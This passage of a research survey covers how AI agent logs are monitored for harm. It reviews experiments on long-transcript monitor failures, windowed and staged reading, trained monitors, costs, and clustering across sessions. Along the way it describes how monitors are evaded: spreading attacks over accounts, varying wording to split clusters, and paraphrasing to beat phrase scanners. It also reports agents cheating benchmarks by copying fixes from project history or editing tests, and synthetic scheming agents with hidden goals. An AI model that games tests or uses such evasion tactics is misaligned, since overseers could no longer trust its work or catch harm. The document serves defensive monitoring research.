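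The researchers made long test cases in two ways. First, they padded transcripts in which an agent subtly disables a firewall with harmless coding sessions. Second, they took harmless sessions and attached a malicious command to one of the agent's own commands in each. The malicious command either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a program. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each transcript whole and answered true or false to a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. The researchers adjusted the prompt's wording for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

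When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the firewall cases, the models missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The models also caught fewer of the attached commands in long sessions, even though those commands were obvious. Detection was worst when the harmful part was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better.

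This is a particular problem for searches of past activity, because an offline monitor reading a finished run may have to find a harmful action anywhere in many hours of work. The action a blocking monitor has to judge is always the last one in the transcript.

Martin and Roger tried inserting a reminder after every tool call to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious commands, but not with the subtle firewall cases that had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, helped less. After they trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts of about 65,000 tokens with planted one-line attacks, it became much better at finding similar attacks but showed no statistically significant improvement on the padded firewall cases. Training on artificial logs, such as a company's spending approvals with a policy to check them against, gave small gains on the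 planted commands and made the firewall results worse.

Yang and colleagues found trouble at much shorter lengths. Their agent reads a user's emails to work out what the user owes friends, then pays them. In the harmful versions it makes one of four kinds of mistake or attack:

- It pays an address that differs by one letter from the right one.
- It pays the wrong person for a named role.
- It splits a prohibited transfer of $9,500 into three of $3,100.
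- It spends from a budget that the user had ruled out.

The researchers lengthened the runs with extra email and file searches and sorted them into six length bands, the longest for runs of 50,000 tokens or more. They paired each harmful run with a nearly identical harmless one. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, scored each run from 1 to 5.

Yang and colleagues mainly measure the suspicion gap, which is the average score of harmful runs minus the average score of harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost zero in the band of longest runs. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes scored the harmless runs higher than the harmful ones, a failure the paper calls paranoia. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the harmful runs would also flag their harmless counterparts.

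Both experiments found that harmful and harmless runs are harder to tell apart in long transcripts. Martin and Roger mainly measured misses, while Yang and colleagues saw suspicion of harmless runs rise. Martin and Roger's monitors answered only true or false, so a small loss of confidence could cause a miss without any rise in false alarms. Yang and colleagues' tasks also require more of the monitor. A command that sends data to a strange address looks wrong by itself, but recognizing that a payment to Olivia is wrong requires remembering a file that gives the job to Jake. In two of the four categories, the wrong recipient and the forbidden budget, the monitors separated harmful from harmless runs poorly at every length, so length cannot be the main cause of the poor separation there.

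The way the researchers built the runs may also help explain why the gap collapses at 30,000 tokens. In the misspelled-address category, inserted material made up about 10% of the text in the band just below that length and 47% in the band just above it. The mix of tools changed sharply at the same point. In the split-payments category, however, the gap collapsed even though inserted material stayed at 10% or less in every band.

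*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the effects of length and content in a retrieval task. Models had to find a value in a text of 512 to 32,000 tokens, where the rest of the text was either neutral material or statements in the same format as the answer. At equal length, performance depended mainly on what the filler contained. Just one statement giving the same item a different value made the loss 9 to 110 times larger. Extra payments and emails resemble the evidence a payment monitor needs, which could explain why Yang's monitors failed so early. But retrieving a value is much simpler than judging an agent, and nobody has run this comparison on the two monitoring tasks.

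Some monitors refused to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess every split-payment run under 40,000 tokens, apparently because it misclassified the task as a request for help with money laundering. A developer has to decide how to score a refusal. Storf and colleagues record it as 5 out of 10, which would be a miss under any threshold above 5.

### Reading in windows and in stages

If a transcript is too long to read well, a developer can split it into windows. Careless cuts separate an action from its result. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a method that cuts only at safe points, such as after a tool has returned its result or when the user gives a new instruction. A model assesses each window using a memory carried over from earlier ones, and a final step combines the assessments. The method judges the quality of coding work,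 not its safety, but a monitor could read transcripts the same way.

The memory is the weak point because each note is written before it is clear which details will matter later. In the invented payments example, one window might contain the settings file and the next the command that runs the tests with the live password. The second window looks harmless unless the note from the first mentions that password.

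Splitting a trajectory into windows also causes more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless trajectories with 20 windows. The threshold for flagging a window must therefore be much stricter than for a whole trajectory.

Martin and Roger tested growing windows, in which the monitor rereads everything up to the current action at regular intervals. More frequent readings caught more attacks, because some reading always came soon after the harmful act. However, they also quickly increase the number of tokens the monitor must read. For a run of 1,000 calls with 500 tokens each, a single reading at the end covers 500,000 tokens. Reading after every 100 calls brings the total to 2.75 million, and reading after every call brings it to about 250 million.

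Reading in stages splits the monitor's work into separate tasks. Yang and colleagues call their version a ledger. In the first stage, a model receives the full transcript and a neutral request to extract certain facts. In the misspelled address example, these would include the recipient the user named and the one the agent paid. In the second stage, a model sees only this short list, checks it against safety rules and gives a score from 1 to 5. The two addresses, which differ by one letter, are now only a few lines apart.

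In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, the ledger raised Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap from near zero to over 1.5 for most categories. It also prevented the refusals, because the monitor lists facts in the first stage without having to judge whether a crime occurred. But the neutral list sometimes made the split payments look so ordinary that the monitor gave them low scores in the second stage. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, improved little on the harder categories.

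The comparison favours the ledger in one respect. Its first stage had a separate prompt for each of the four categories of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only the general instruction. Specific instructions can help a great deal. In another experiment, Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models to spot when an assistant had answered with another customer's data. Some cases were obvious. Telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average accuracy from 59% to 84%, with no change in how they read the transcript. Someone searching a real log for unknown kinds of harm cannot give such a hint.

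The ledger passes every run to its second stage, whereas a two-stage scan saves money by passing on only the runs its first stage flags. *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates the effect for stages that err independently. Their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. A first stage with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, followed by a second with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, gives a combined recall of 76.5% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Where one item in 20 is harmful, adding the second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. In the July log, the same two stages would catch four or five of the six harmful runs and raise about 4,200 false alarms.

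Real monitors may make correlated errors, and the paper says that prompting the same model twice amounts to one detector with extra delay. It recommends that the second stage use a different developer's model, different evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake.

### Trained monitors

Developers can also train a model to be a monitor. Guard models, which companies use to screen chat messages, do poorly as monitors without further training. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that they often had extremely low recall on agent trajectories, below 10% for Google's ShieldGemma, and that general-purpose models did much better. The researchers suspect that guard models do poorly because they were trained on single prompts and short conversations.

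Newer methods train monitors on complete trajectories. *BraveGuard* (2026) labelled each training trajectory as safe or unsafe, with a risk category and a short rationale that points to the commands, file changes or data access behind the label. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, selected about 1,000 especially informative examples and trained models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on them. These small models matched GPT-5.4 on the paper's tests. That would make monitoring much cheaper, but the trajectories in the main test set average under 4,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the length of a long coding session.

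*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method for longer runs. One model, the compressor, condenses the whole trajectory into 16 vectors, which are lists of numbers rather than readable text. A second model, the reader, receives these vectors along with the full trajectory and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. Training the two together on labelled runs teaches the compressor to keep whatever helps the reader. Because the compressor processes the ending before it condenses the beginning, it avoids the problem of the carried-over note.

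On one test set, TRACE caught between 85% and 89% of unsafe runs when built on four different small models. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same models caught between 57% and 69%. On a separate test, as conversations grew longer, TRACE's safety rate fell from 79% to 76%, while the rate for a rival method with a running memory fell from 78% to 55%. TRACE does not reduce the amount of text that must be processed, and a human reviewer cannot inspect its vectors to see why it flagged a run.

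Storf and colleagues made the most direct comparison between training a monitor and writing a better prompt. They had no real examples of scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal of its own, so they generated 2,000 synthetic trajectories in two sets, with half of the trajectories harmful. For the first set, one model wrote a whole trajectory, a second model rated its realism, and the first rewrote it until it scored at least 7 out of 10. For the second set, one model acted as an agent with a hidden goal and another simulated its computer. A checker that was given the intended attack then discarded trajectories in which the attack failed.

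They tested on runs in which agents executed real code. Choosing the best of 15 prompts and three models produced the score of about 0.87. Further rewriting, by hand or with automatic optimisers, mostly added nothing or made results worse. They then fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on all 2,000 trajectories. This did no better than choosing a good prompt, which raised the model's score by 0.19. The fine-tuning was a small pilot with one model and one training configuration, on runs of at most 24,000 tokens. They couldn't repeat it on the leading closed models because the companies' fine-tuning services rejected training data about scheming.

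When the researchers chose and refined a prompt using 1,000 runs from the test environments, the monitor scored 0.81, no better than before. A gap between synthetic and real runs therefore does not seem to explain the ceiling. The cause may be that an agent's visible actions often contain too little evidence. The monitors failed most often when the hidden goal had a plausible technical reason, when the agent seemed merely too helpful, or when it openly described what it was doing in harmless terms.

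Training a monitor helps most when the alternative is an untrained small model or a guard model built for chat. There is much weaker evidence that a trained monitor beats a well-prompted frontier model on long agent runs.

### What it costs to read a log

Caldwell and colleagues recorded the cost of each judgment at June 2026 prices. The table uses those costs to show the cost of checking every call separately in a trajectory of 49 calls, the average in their study. The last two columns scale this to the size of Anthropic's July log and to 100 million trajectories.

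| Monitor and context | One trajectory | 141,006 trajectories | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, request and calls | $0.16 | $22,000 | $16 million |
| GLM-5.2, full transcript | $0.29 | $42,000 | $29 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8, request only | $0.21 | $29,000 | $21 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8, full transcript | $0.86 | $122,000 | $86 million |

An offline monitor is far cheaper because it can read each finished run just once. If a whole run is about twice as long as the average portion the monitor saw, one reading by GLM-5.2 would cost about 1.2 cents. That comes to $1,700 for the July log and $1.2 million for 100 million runs of this length.

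The cost of reading a transcript rises in proportion to its length. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading a 500,000-token transcript once costs 50 cents. Reading 141,006 such transcripts would cost about $70,000, and reading 100 million would cost about $50 million. Rereading after every 100 calls, as in the earlier example, would multiply these costs by 5.5.

Monitoring is cheaper when simple rules filter steps before a language model judges them. In *StepShield* (2026), fixed text-matching rules settled 74.2% of steps, and a language model judged the rest at $0.0003 each. For 49 steps, this reduces the cost from about 1.5 cents to 0.4 cents. But the language model doesn't check steps that the rules pass as safe, and the harmful command in the payments example would probably be one of them.

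Having people review the flags is likely to cost more than running the models. When GLM-5.2 was shown the request and earlier calls, it wrongly flagged about 7% of the permitted calls, or three to four in each harmless run of 49 calls. At that rate, it would raise about half a million false flags on the July log, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours. Ordinary work should trigger fewer, since Caldwell and colleagues chose tasks that bring agents close to the boundary, but the monitor would still be a small part of the total cost.

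A flag on a long trajectory also leaves the reviewer to find the harmful step. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find such steps in runs averaging 24 steps, where any failure arose without an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones. It scored 46 when it also had to locate the risky steps and name the broad type of failure, and 36 when it had to name the exact type, even though the researchers accepted locations up to three steps away.

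### Test sets and real logs

Harmful runs make up half of Storf's 7,500 test runs, nearly half of the 1,000 in AgentDoG 1.5's main test, and 72% of the 596 in HINTBench. Caldwell and colleagues deliberately kept the natural rate of violations in their tasks, but violations still made up 7.7% of calls. Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the share of harmful examples, so the scores from these tests don't apply to a log with one harmful run in 23,500.

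The tests contain too few harmless runs to measure a very low false-positive rate, although in principle neither recall nor the false-positive rate depends on the mix of harmful and harmless runs. If a monitor flagged none of the 3,750 harmless runs in Storf's set, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.08% by the rule of three. At that rate, the July log would produce about 110 false alarms and at most six true ones. The same calculation for AgentDoG 1.5's 503 safe runs gives up to about 840 false alarms.

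Most of the harmful cases are constructed, and how researchers construct them affects how easy they are to catch. Storf and colleagues gave agents a secret malicious task, deleted the instruction from the transcript, and kept only the runs in which the agent succeeded. This removed about 49% of the runs with a secret task, but a company would also want to know about failed attempts. For HINTBench, three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate trajectories, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. They discarded the 29% on which annotators disagreed, though in a real log the disputed cases may be the ones that most need a good monitor.

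Some constructed cases count as harmful only because their makers labelled them that way. In one of Storf's synthetic training transcripts, a user asks an agent to test two models for safety. The agent finds 58 duplicate questions in the test, deletes the harder version of each pair, and reports this as an improvement in data quality. The researchers labelled this sabotage, but an honest agent with poor judgment could have left the same record.

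Building test scenarios can also introduce accidental clues. Xu found one in an early version of the customer-data test, where the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A simple statistical check revealed the pattern after two leading language models had approved all 40 scenarios as sound. Correcting the flaw overturned three of Xu's findings.

The corrected test puts a number on how much a single transcript can reveal. Xu uses balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless runs that the monitor correctly passes, so guessing scores 50%. For any monitor that reads one transcript:

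balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

P₀ and P₁ are the probability distributions of transcripts from harmless and harmful runs. The total variation distance between them (TV) is 0 if every transcript is equally likely in both kinds of run and 1 if no transcript can occur in both. If an assistant gives a customer a plausible address that belongs to someone else, the transcript looks the same as one with a correct reply. TV is then 0, and no monitor can do better than chance. All nine models scored at about chance.

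When the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, TV was 1 and a 20-line program scored 100%. The models averaged only 61%, so they were also missing evidence that was in the transcript. For leaks that one transcript could not reveal, the models needed a second run. Xu repeated the request after changing the other customer's data and gave the models a rule for comparing the two replies, which raised accuracy to 90%. Accuracy stayed at 50% when Xu asked the models to imagine the second run. Monitors that read one trajectory at a time face a similar limit when agents spread harm over several trajectories, because no single transcript may contain enough to reveal it.

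## Experiments with searches across many trajectories

Suppose one agent session maps a company's network, another checks which of a list of passwords still work, and another copies a folder to an outside server. Each could be an administrator's ordinary request. But if one unauthorized person is behind all three, they are stages of a break-in, and a monitor that reads one trajectory at a time is unlikely to detect it. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein et al., 2026) presents Meerkat, a search method for cases like this, where separate, innocent-looking requests together support a hacking workflow.

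*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

Harm can also pass from one session to another through a file or database. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives the example of a secret setting that one session rewrites as neutral prose for a weekly digest. A later session sends the digest outside the company with a status update, and nothing in that session's transcript marks the text as secret.

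Brown and colleagues measured how much a monitor misses when an attack is split up. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, monitor agents working on exercises from security competitions. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly all attacks carried out in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate accounts.

A monitor could read trajectories together, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Anthropic's July log contains about 9.9 billion pairs of runs. At the earlier estimate of 1.2 cents for GLM-5.2 to read a short run once, reading both runs in every pair would cost about $240 million. An attack may also involve more than two runs, which would add more combinations to check.

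Giving one model the whole log doesn't work well either. Even a context window of 10 million tokens, the largest that Azarafrooz lists, holds only 20 coding sessions of 500,000 tokens each. Performance also drops long before the window is full. Azarafrooz compared a judge that saw one session at a time with a model that received every user message in order. Both had about half the recall on attacks that showed only across sessions that they had on attacks buried among other messages. A third design passed only the 50 most suspicious fragments to the same model, and its recall held up on both sets.

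The test is small, with 54 scenarios per set, and only 12 in the harder set were invisible to a reader given one session at a time. Azarafrooz, who works at a security company, used only Claude models and unrefined prompts. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the result agrees with the experiments on long single transcripts.

### Gathering related trajectories into clusters

Clustering reduces the number of combinations by grouping similar trajectories before any close reading. A program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things have similar numbers, so the program then groups embeddings that are close together.

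In Meerkat, an auditor first states the violation in plain language, for example that several users' requests together form an attack on one company. The software clusters the trajectories, and an AI agent then searches the collection adaptively, using what it finds to decide where to look next. If it finds a session that tests passwords for a particular network, it can look for other sessions involving that network, even if none of them would seem worth opening on its own.

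Brown and colleagues built a related system that works on live traffic and can refuse a request. It processes each request in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system computes an embedding and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
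3. The cluster stores its most suspicious conversations and discards duplicates.
4. If the request scores high enough, or if its cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material from other sessions, another model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Several weak signals in a cluster can trigger a review that none would trigger alone. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that a single request needs a score of 0.8 for review, while a cluster needs its five highest scores to add up to more than 2. Five requests from different accounts that score 0.45 each would total 2.25 and exceed the cluster's threshold. The system compares each request with the cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation, so the comparison takes little compute. About 99% of requests took hardly longer than with an ordinary monitor.

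Brown and colleagues hid their divided attacks among conversations from harmless coding and web agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clusters | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
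| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | With clusters | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.0% |

Clustering helped at both levels of background traffic, though Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows when harmless traffic grows very large. Even at the higher level, about one conversation in 100 was harmful. Harm was far rarer in the July log, where a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 2,100 false alarms. Both monitors used GPT-4.1-mini, which dates from April 2025. A stronger model might detect more when reading each conversation separately, which would reduce the benefit of clustering.

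The system also depends on grouping the parts of an attack in the same cluster. Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor attacked it for two months and found that changes in vocabulary could spread related requests over neighbouring clusters. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several nearby clusters. The tests also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught more attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules as they accumulated across sessions, because people making these attempts tend to reuse variations of the same prompt.

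### When harmless users also act alike

A cluster of similar activity is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary users also produce such clusters. A homework deadline sends many students to the same problem, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied this difficulty using real chat traffic and simulated attackers, which were groups of accounts that jointly collected a model's answers to train a copy of it.

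Khilar's detectors look for the most unusually coordinated group each week. They can catch a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive group of harmless users. When attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts, the best detectors caught simple campaigns in most weeks. They also raised an alarm in about 80% of the weeks in which a simulated customer used several accounts to test the model's mathematics, which looked the same as an attempt to copy the model.

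Khilar found no detector that kept false alarms low and still caught many campaigns when the attacker share was 2.5% or less. As a group, the attackers' accounts still looked unusual enough to trigger an alarm, but the software no longer picked out the right accounts to examine together. An investigator who already knows some of a campaign's accounts is in a much better position. Given 30% of them, a search for others that moved in the same direction recovered 96% to 100% of the group. These figures are optimistic because Khilar supplied the group's size and set the threshold in hindsight.

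These experiments used chat accounts, but agent logs often contain better links than similar wording. For instance, the 1,200 communicating agents at OpenAI all used the same package store, so an investigator can search tool calls for its address. Khilar finds that comparing what users ask works best as a supplement to other evidence connecting their accounts.

### Comparing groups without describing the harm

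Meerkat needs a description of the violation, and an auditor can't describe a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example of a monitor missing cheating that it hadn't been told about. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, some agents used the command git log to look through a project's history, found the official repair there and copied it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such action and asked whether anything was suspicious, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating once they told it about the trick. This is a single example, but git log is a routine command, and a monitor has to know that the history contains the repair to see anything wrong with using it.

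The tool Hodoscope relies on the observation that misbehaviour is often more common in one group of runs than another, and doesn't use a model to judge the runs. The groups might be runs by different models on the same test, or runs by one model on different kinds of task.

Hodoscope first splits every trajectory into actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines that state what the agent did and why it probably did it. The summary leaves out file names, project names and similar details. For example, it describes printing lines 360 to 380 of a particular file as reading a range of lines from a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. When summaries include these details, actions tend to cluster by project rather than by behaviour.

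The software then computes an embedding of each summary and places it as a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. For each group it estimates how densely the points cover every part of the map. The difference for group g at point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − average of f_h(p) over the other groups h

where f is a group's estimated density, scaled so that a group's size makes no difference. The map shows positive values in red and negative values in blue. If one model's actions are eight times as dense in some area as the average of the others, that area is red, and a reviewer can click on points there to read the original actions. The reviewer decides whether they are harmful, since a red area may only mean that one model prefers another way of debugging.

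Hodoscope can also suggest an order for reading the actions. It starts with the action where the density difference is largest. At each later step, it multiplies a weight based on this difference by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, for each remaining action, and picks the one with the highest product. This lets the reviewer see different kinds of distinctive behaviour without reading many versions of the same one.

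### What the comparison found

Zhong and colleagues discovered a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite most of a project's code after it is removed. The project's history still contained the original code. In a comparison of 15 models, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of searches through this history, because the agent was finding the original code and copying it.

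After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks and that those four models each lost two. Drops that small could be partly due to chance variation between runs. The evidence of copying is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5, because the reviewers could see the copying in its actions and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy.

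The researchers also checked whether Hodoscope could recover already documented cheating without being given a description of it. One experiment used SWE-bench runs of the model iQuest-Coder-V1, which had exploited project histories. Its git log commands formed a cluster that stood out on the map and made up 2.0% of its actions. Another experiment used ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution, so any agent that passes has cheated. The map separated several ways of cheating, such as editing the tests and adding code that recognises a particular test. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what cheating on it looked like when they read the map, although Hodoscope had no description of it.

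For all three benchmarks, the researchers measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that clearly cheat | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Hodoscope's order | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
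| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the densest areas of the suspected model's own map worked about as well, presumably because cheating was common enough to form a dense cluster.

These figures measure how soon a reviewer sees one example, and are only weak evidence of how well the reviewer would find the rest. On average, only 1.2 of the first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order were clear cheating on ImpossibleBench, and 1.3 on SWE-bench. The researchers also counted only actions from the group where they knew the cheating was, but an auditor checking 15 models doesn't know in advance which map to read.

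The pipeline is fairly cheap. Summarising and embedding 11,855 actions cost about $35, or 0.3 cents each. If the 141,006 runs in the July log had 49 actions each, the average in the ScopeJudge experiment, processing them all would cost about $20,000. Older and weaker models performed nearly as well, so the cost could be much lower.

### Turning a discovery into instructions for a monitor

Once people have found a new kind of cheating, they can describe it to an ordinary monitor. Zhong and colleagues spent under ten minutes choosing six examples from the ImpossibleBench map and added them, with comments, to a monitor's instructions. The original instructions already told the monitor to look for cheating and said that editing tests was never acceptable.

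They measured the effect mainly by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. AUC equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

| Monitor | AUC before | AUC after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
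| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The recall columns use a threshold that allows 5% false positives. The model with the largest AUC gain, 6.5 points (0.065), caught no cheating runs at that threshold before or after. GPT-4.1 improved in both AUC and recall. The strongest monitor lost 4.1 points of AUC and missed three times as many cheating runs as before, perhaps because the examples focused it on particular tricks, so it relied less on its own broader judgment.

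The researchers tried only one set of examples, which they took from the same benchmark they used to test the monitors. Different wording might avoid the harm to strong models. The experiment gives someone running a current frontier model little reason to add such examples without testing them first.

### Letting models propose the patterns

Hodoscope leaves interpretation to a person, but models can also identify candidate patterns. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the data company Scale AI that separates proposing a pattern from testing it. Some AI agents generate hypotheses from a small sample of trajectories. Others take one hypothesis each, check it against every trajectory, and compare groups such as successful and failed runs. The final report includes only confirmed hypotheses, with their frequency and references to the supporting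 trajectories.

On one set of difficult academic questions, the system reported that 94 of 112 wrong answers involving Python code came from programs that ran without error but modelled the problem wrongly. Checking a claim against every run helps avoid basing a theory on a few memorable transcripts. It doesn't reveal patterns that the sample missed, and a small sample will miss most rare ones.

Manglik and colleagues built the system to improve agents and mostly evaluated it for that purpose. Experts who used its reports raised an agent's score by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for the best alternative. The reports explained failures in more depth and with better evidence than those of competing systems, but the system detected a similar range of problems.

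There is some evidence that models can build a useful list of categories from scratch. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares categories an automated system derived from trajectories with lists experts made by reading about 500 trajectories on each of three benchmarks. The automated categories covered at least 70% of the experts' failure types on every benchmark and 91% on one. They also included failures the experts hadn't listed, such as an agent announcing a change of plan but not making it. However, matching a list of failure types is easier than finding every instance, and a type had to be fairly common to appear on the experts' lists.

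Both systems use language models to read trajectories, which becomes expensive in very large logs. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper approach from the security company Rival. The software stores an embedding of every message, tool call and result, and groups millions of them into clusters without calling a language model. A model reads only a small sample from each cluster to name it. Engineers and AI agents can then search the full text for particular commands or error messages, or count how often runs pass from one cluster to another.

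Dar supports the design mainly with examples of repeated patterns, so the design's recall on harmful actions is unknown. Long blocks of code can distort the clusters, and categories built from old runs may fit new behaviour badly. The simplest version assigns each new step to the closest existing cluster, so a harmful action unlike anything before it would get the label of a familiar activity.

### One harmful act in 500,000 trajectories

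The invented agent described earlier ran a payments program's tests with the live password and deleted 212 customer records. Suppose its run is the only harmful one among 500,000, many of which also run tests. At 49 actions per run, the log contains 24.5 million actions, only one of which deleted the records.

A search like Meerkat's begins with a description, and an auditor could reasonably supply one, such as an agent changing live data without permission. Getting the search agent to open the right trajectory is harder. Clustering would probably put it among thousands of other sessions that repaired tests, and no related harmful run would lead the agent there. If that cluster held 5,000 trajectories and the agent read 100 of them at random, it would have a 2% chance of opening the harmful one. The chance would be much better if the auditor knew the live database's address and the agent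 could search the text for it, because a text search can find a single match as easily as a thousand.

The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues built looks for suspicious material from several sessions, so its clusters would not help detect this act, which has no related acts in other sessions. Detection would depend entirely on the score from its ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time.

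Hodoscope would probably do worst. Its summarising model is instructed to describe actions that do the same thing in nearly the same words and to omit project-specific names. It would summarise the harmful command as something like "run the test suite", so the command's point would fall in the middle of a dense cluster of ordinary test runs. Even if the summary mentioned the deleted records, a single point would hardly change the density of a group of millions. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in very few trajectories may form no visible cluster.

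Harmless actions can be odd too, so looking for isolated points instead may not help reviewers find harmful ones. On all three benchmarks, reaching the first case of cheating took longer on average when the researchers spread their selection over the map without regard to density than when they selected actions in random order. A reviewer going in random order would read about 12 million actions on average to find a single harmful one among 24.5 million. Even if Hodoscope's best reduction, a factor of 23, still applied, about 530,000 readings would remain, or nearly 9,000 hours of work at a minute each.

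None of the experiments measured how well these methods find behaviour anywhere near as rare as one in 500,000. Hodoscope's results are for benchmark cheating that made up between 1.1% and 17.3% of the actions in the suspected group, and the example from Manglik and colleagues is an error that occurred in more than a third of all runs. In the harder test of the clustering monitor, about 1% of conversations were harmful, which is still about 5,000 times that rate. The experiments support using these methods to find repeated behaviour, but they don't establish how many rare harmful acts the methods would miss.

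A repeated pattern can still help people find later, rarer cases. Hodoscope needed many instances of copying to reveal the flaw in Commit0, but anyone who knows about the flaw can search every new trajectory for commands that open a project's history. Dar describes storing such searches as permanent checks, which would flag even one instance. Many agents open a project's history for legitimate reasons, so a model or a person would still have to read how each agent used it.

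## Anomaly detection on tool calls and system records

Anomaly detection needs much less reading than most of the searches described so far, which need a language model to read, or at least summarise, what agents did. A program compares each new trajectory with a description of normal activity and reports how much they differ. The program can use tool calls or the records that the operating system produces while the tools run. The approach comes from computer security, where teams have used it since the 1990s to look for intruders in logs too large to read.

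### Fixed rules

The simplest detectors are rules that people write. A rule might flag any command that reads a password file, or any connection to an address outside an approved list. The filter for internet addresses in Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is a rule of this kind. These rules are not learned from the log, and anything that matches none of them counts as normal. The output lists the rules that matched, so a reviewer can see at once why a run was flagged.

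In the invented payments example, a rule against using the live database's password in a test command would have caught the harmful act immediately, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

Rules that match specific wording also miss paraphrases. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a Cisco scanner that checks the descriptions of an agent's tools for suspicious phrases. They ran it on sessions (the field's usual term for trajectories) in which they had tampered with some of the tools. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions where the attack took effect and 16.3% of the rest. Some of the rest also contained tampered tools that the agent never used, so the 16.3% slightly overstates the scanner's false alarm rate. The 15.9% is low partly because the planted instructions paraphrased the phrases in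 the scanner's rules, and partly because 52 of the 82 malicious designs changed only what a tool did, not its description.

### Frequencies and sequences

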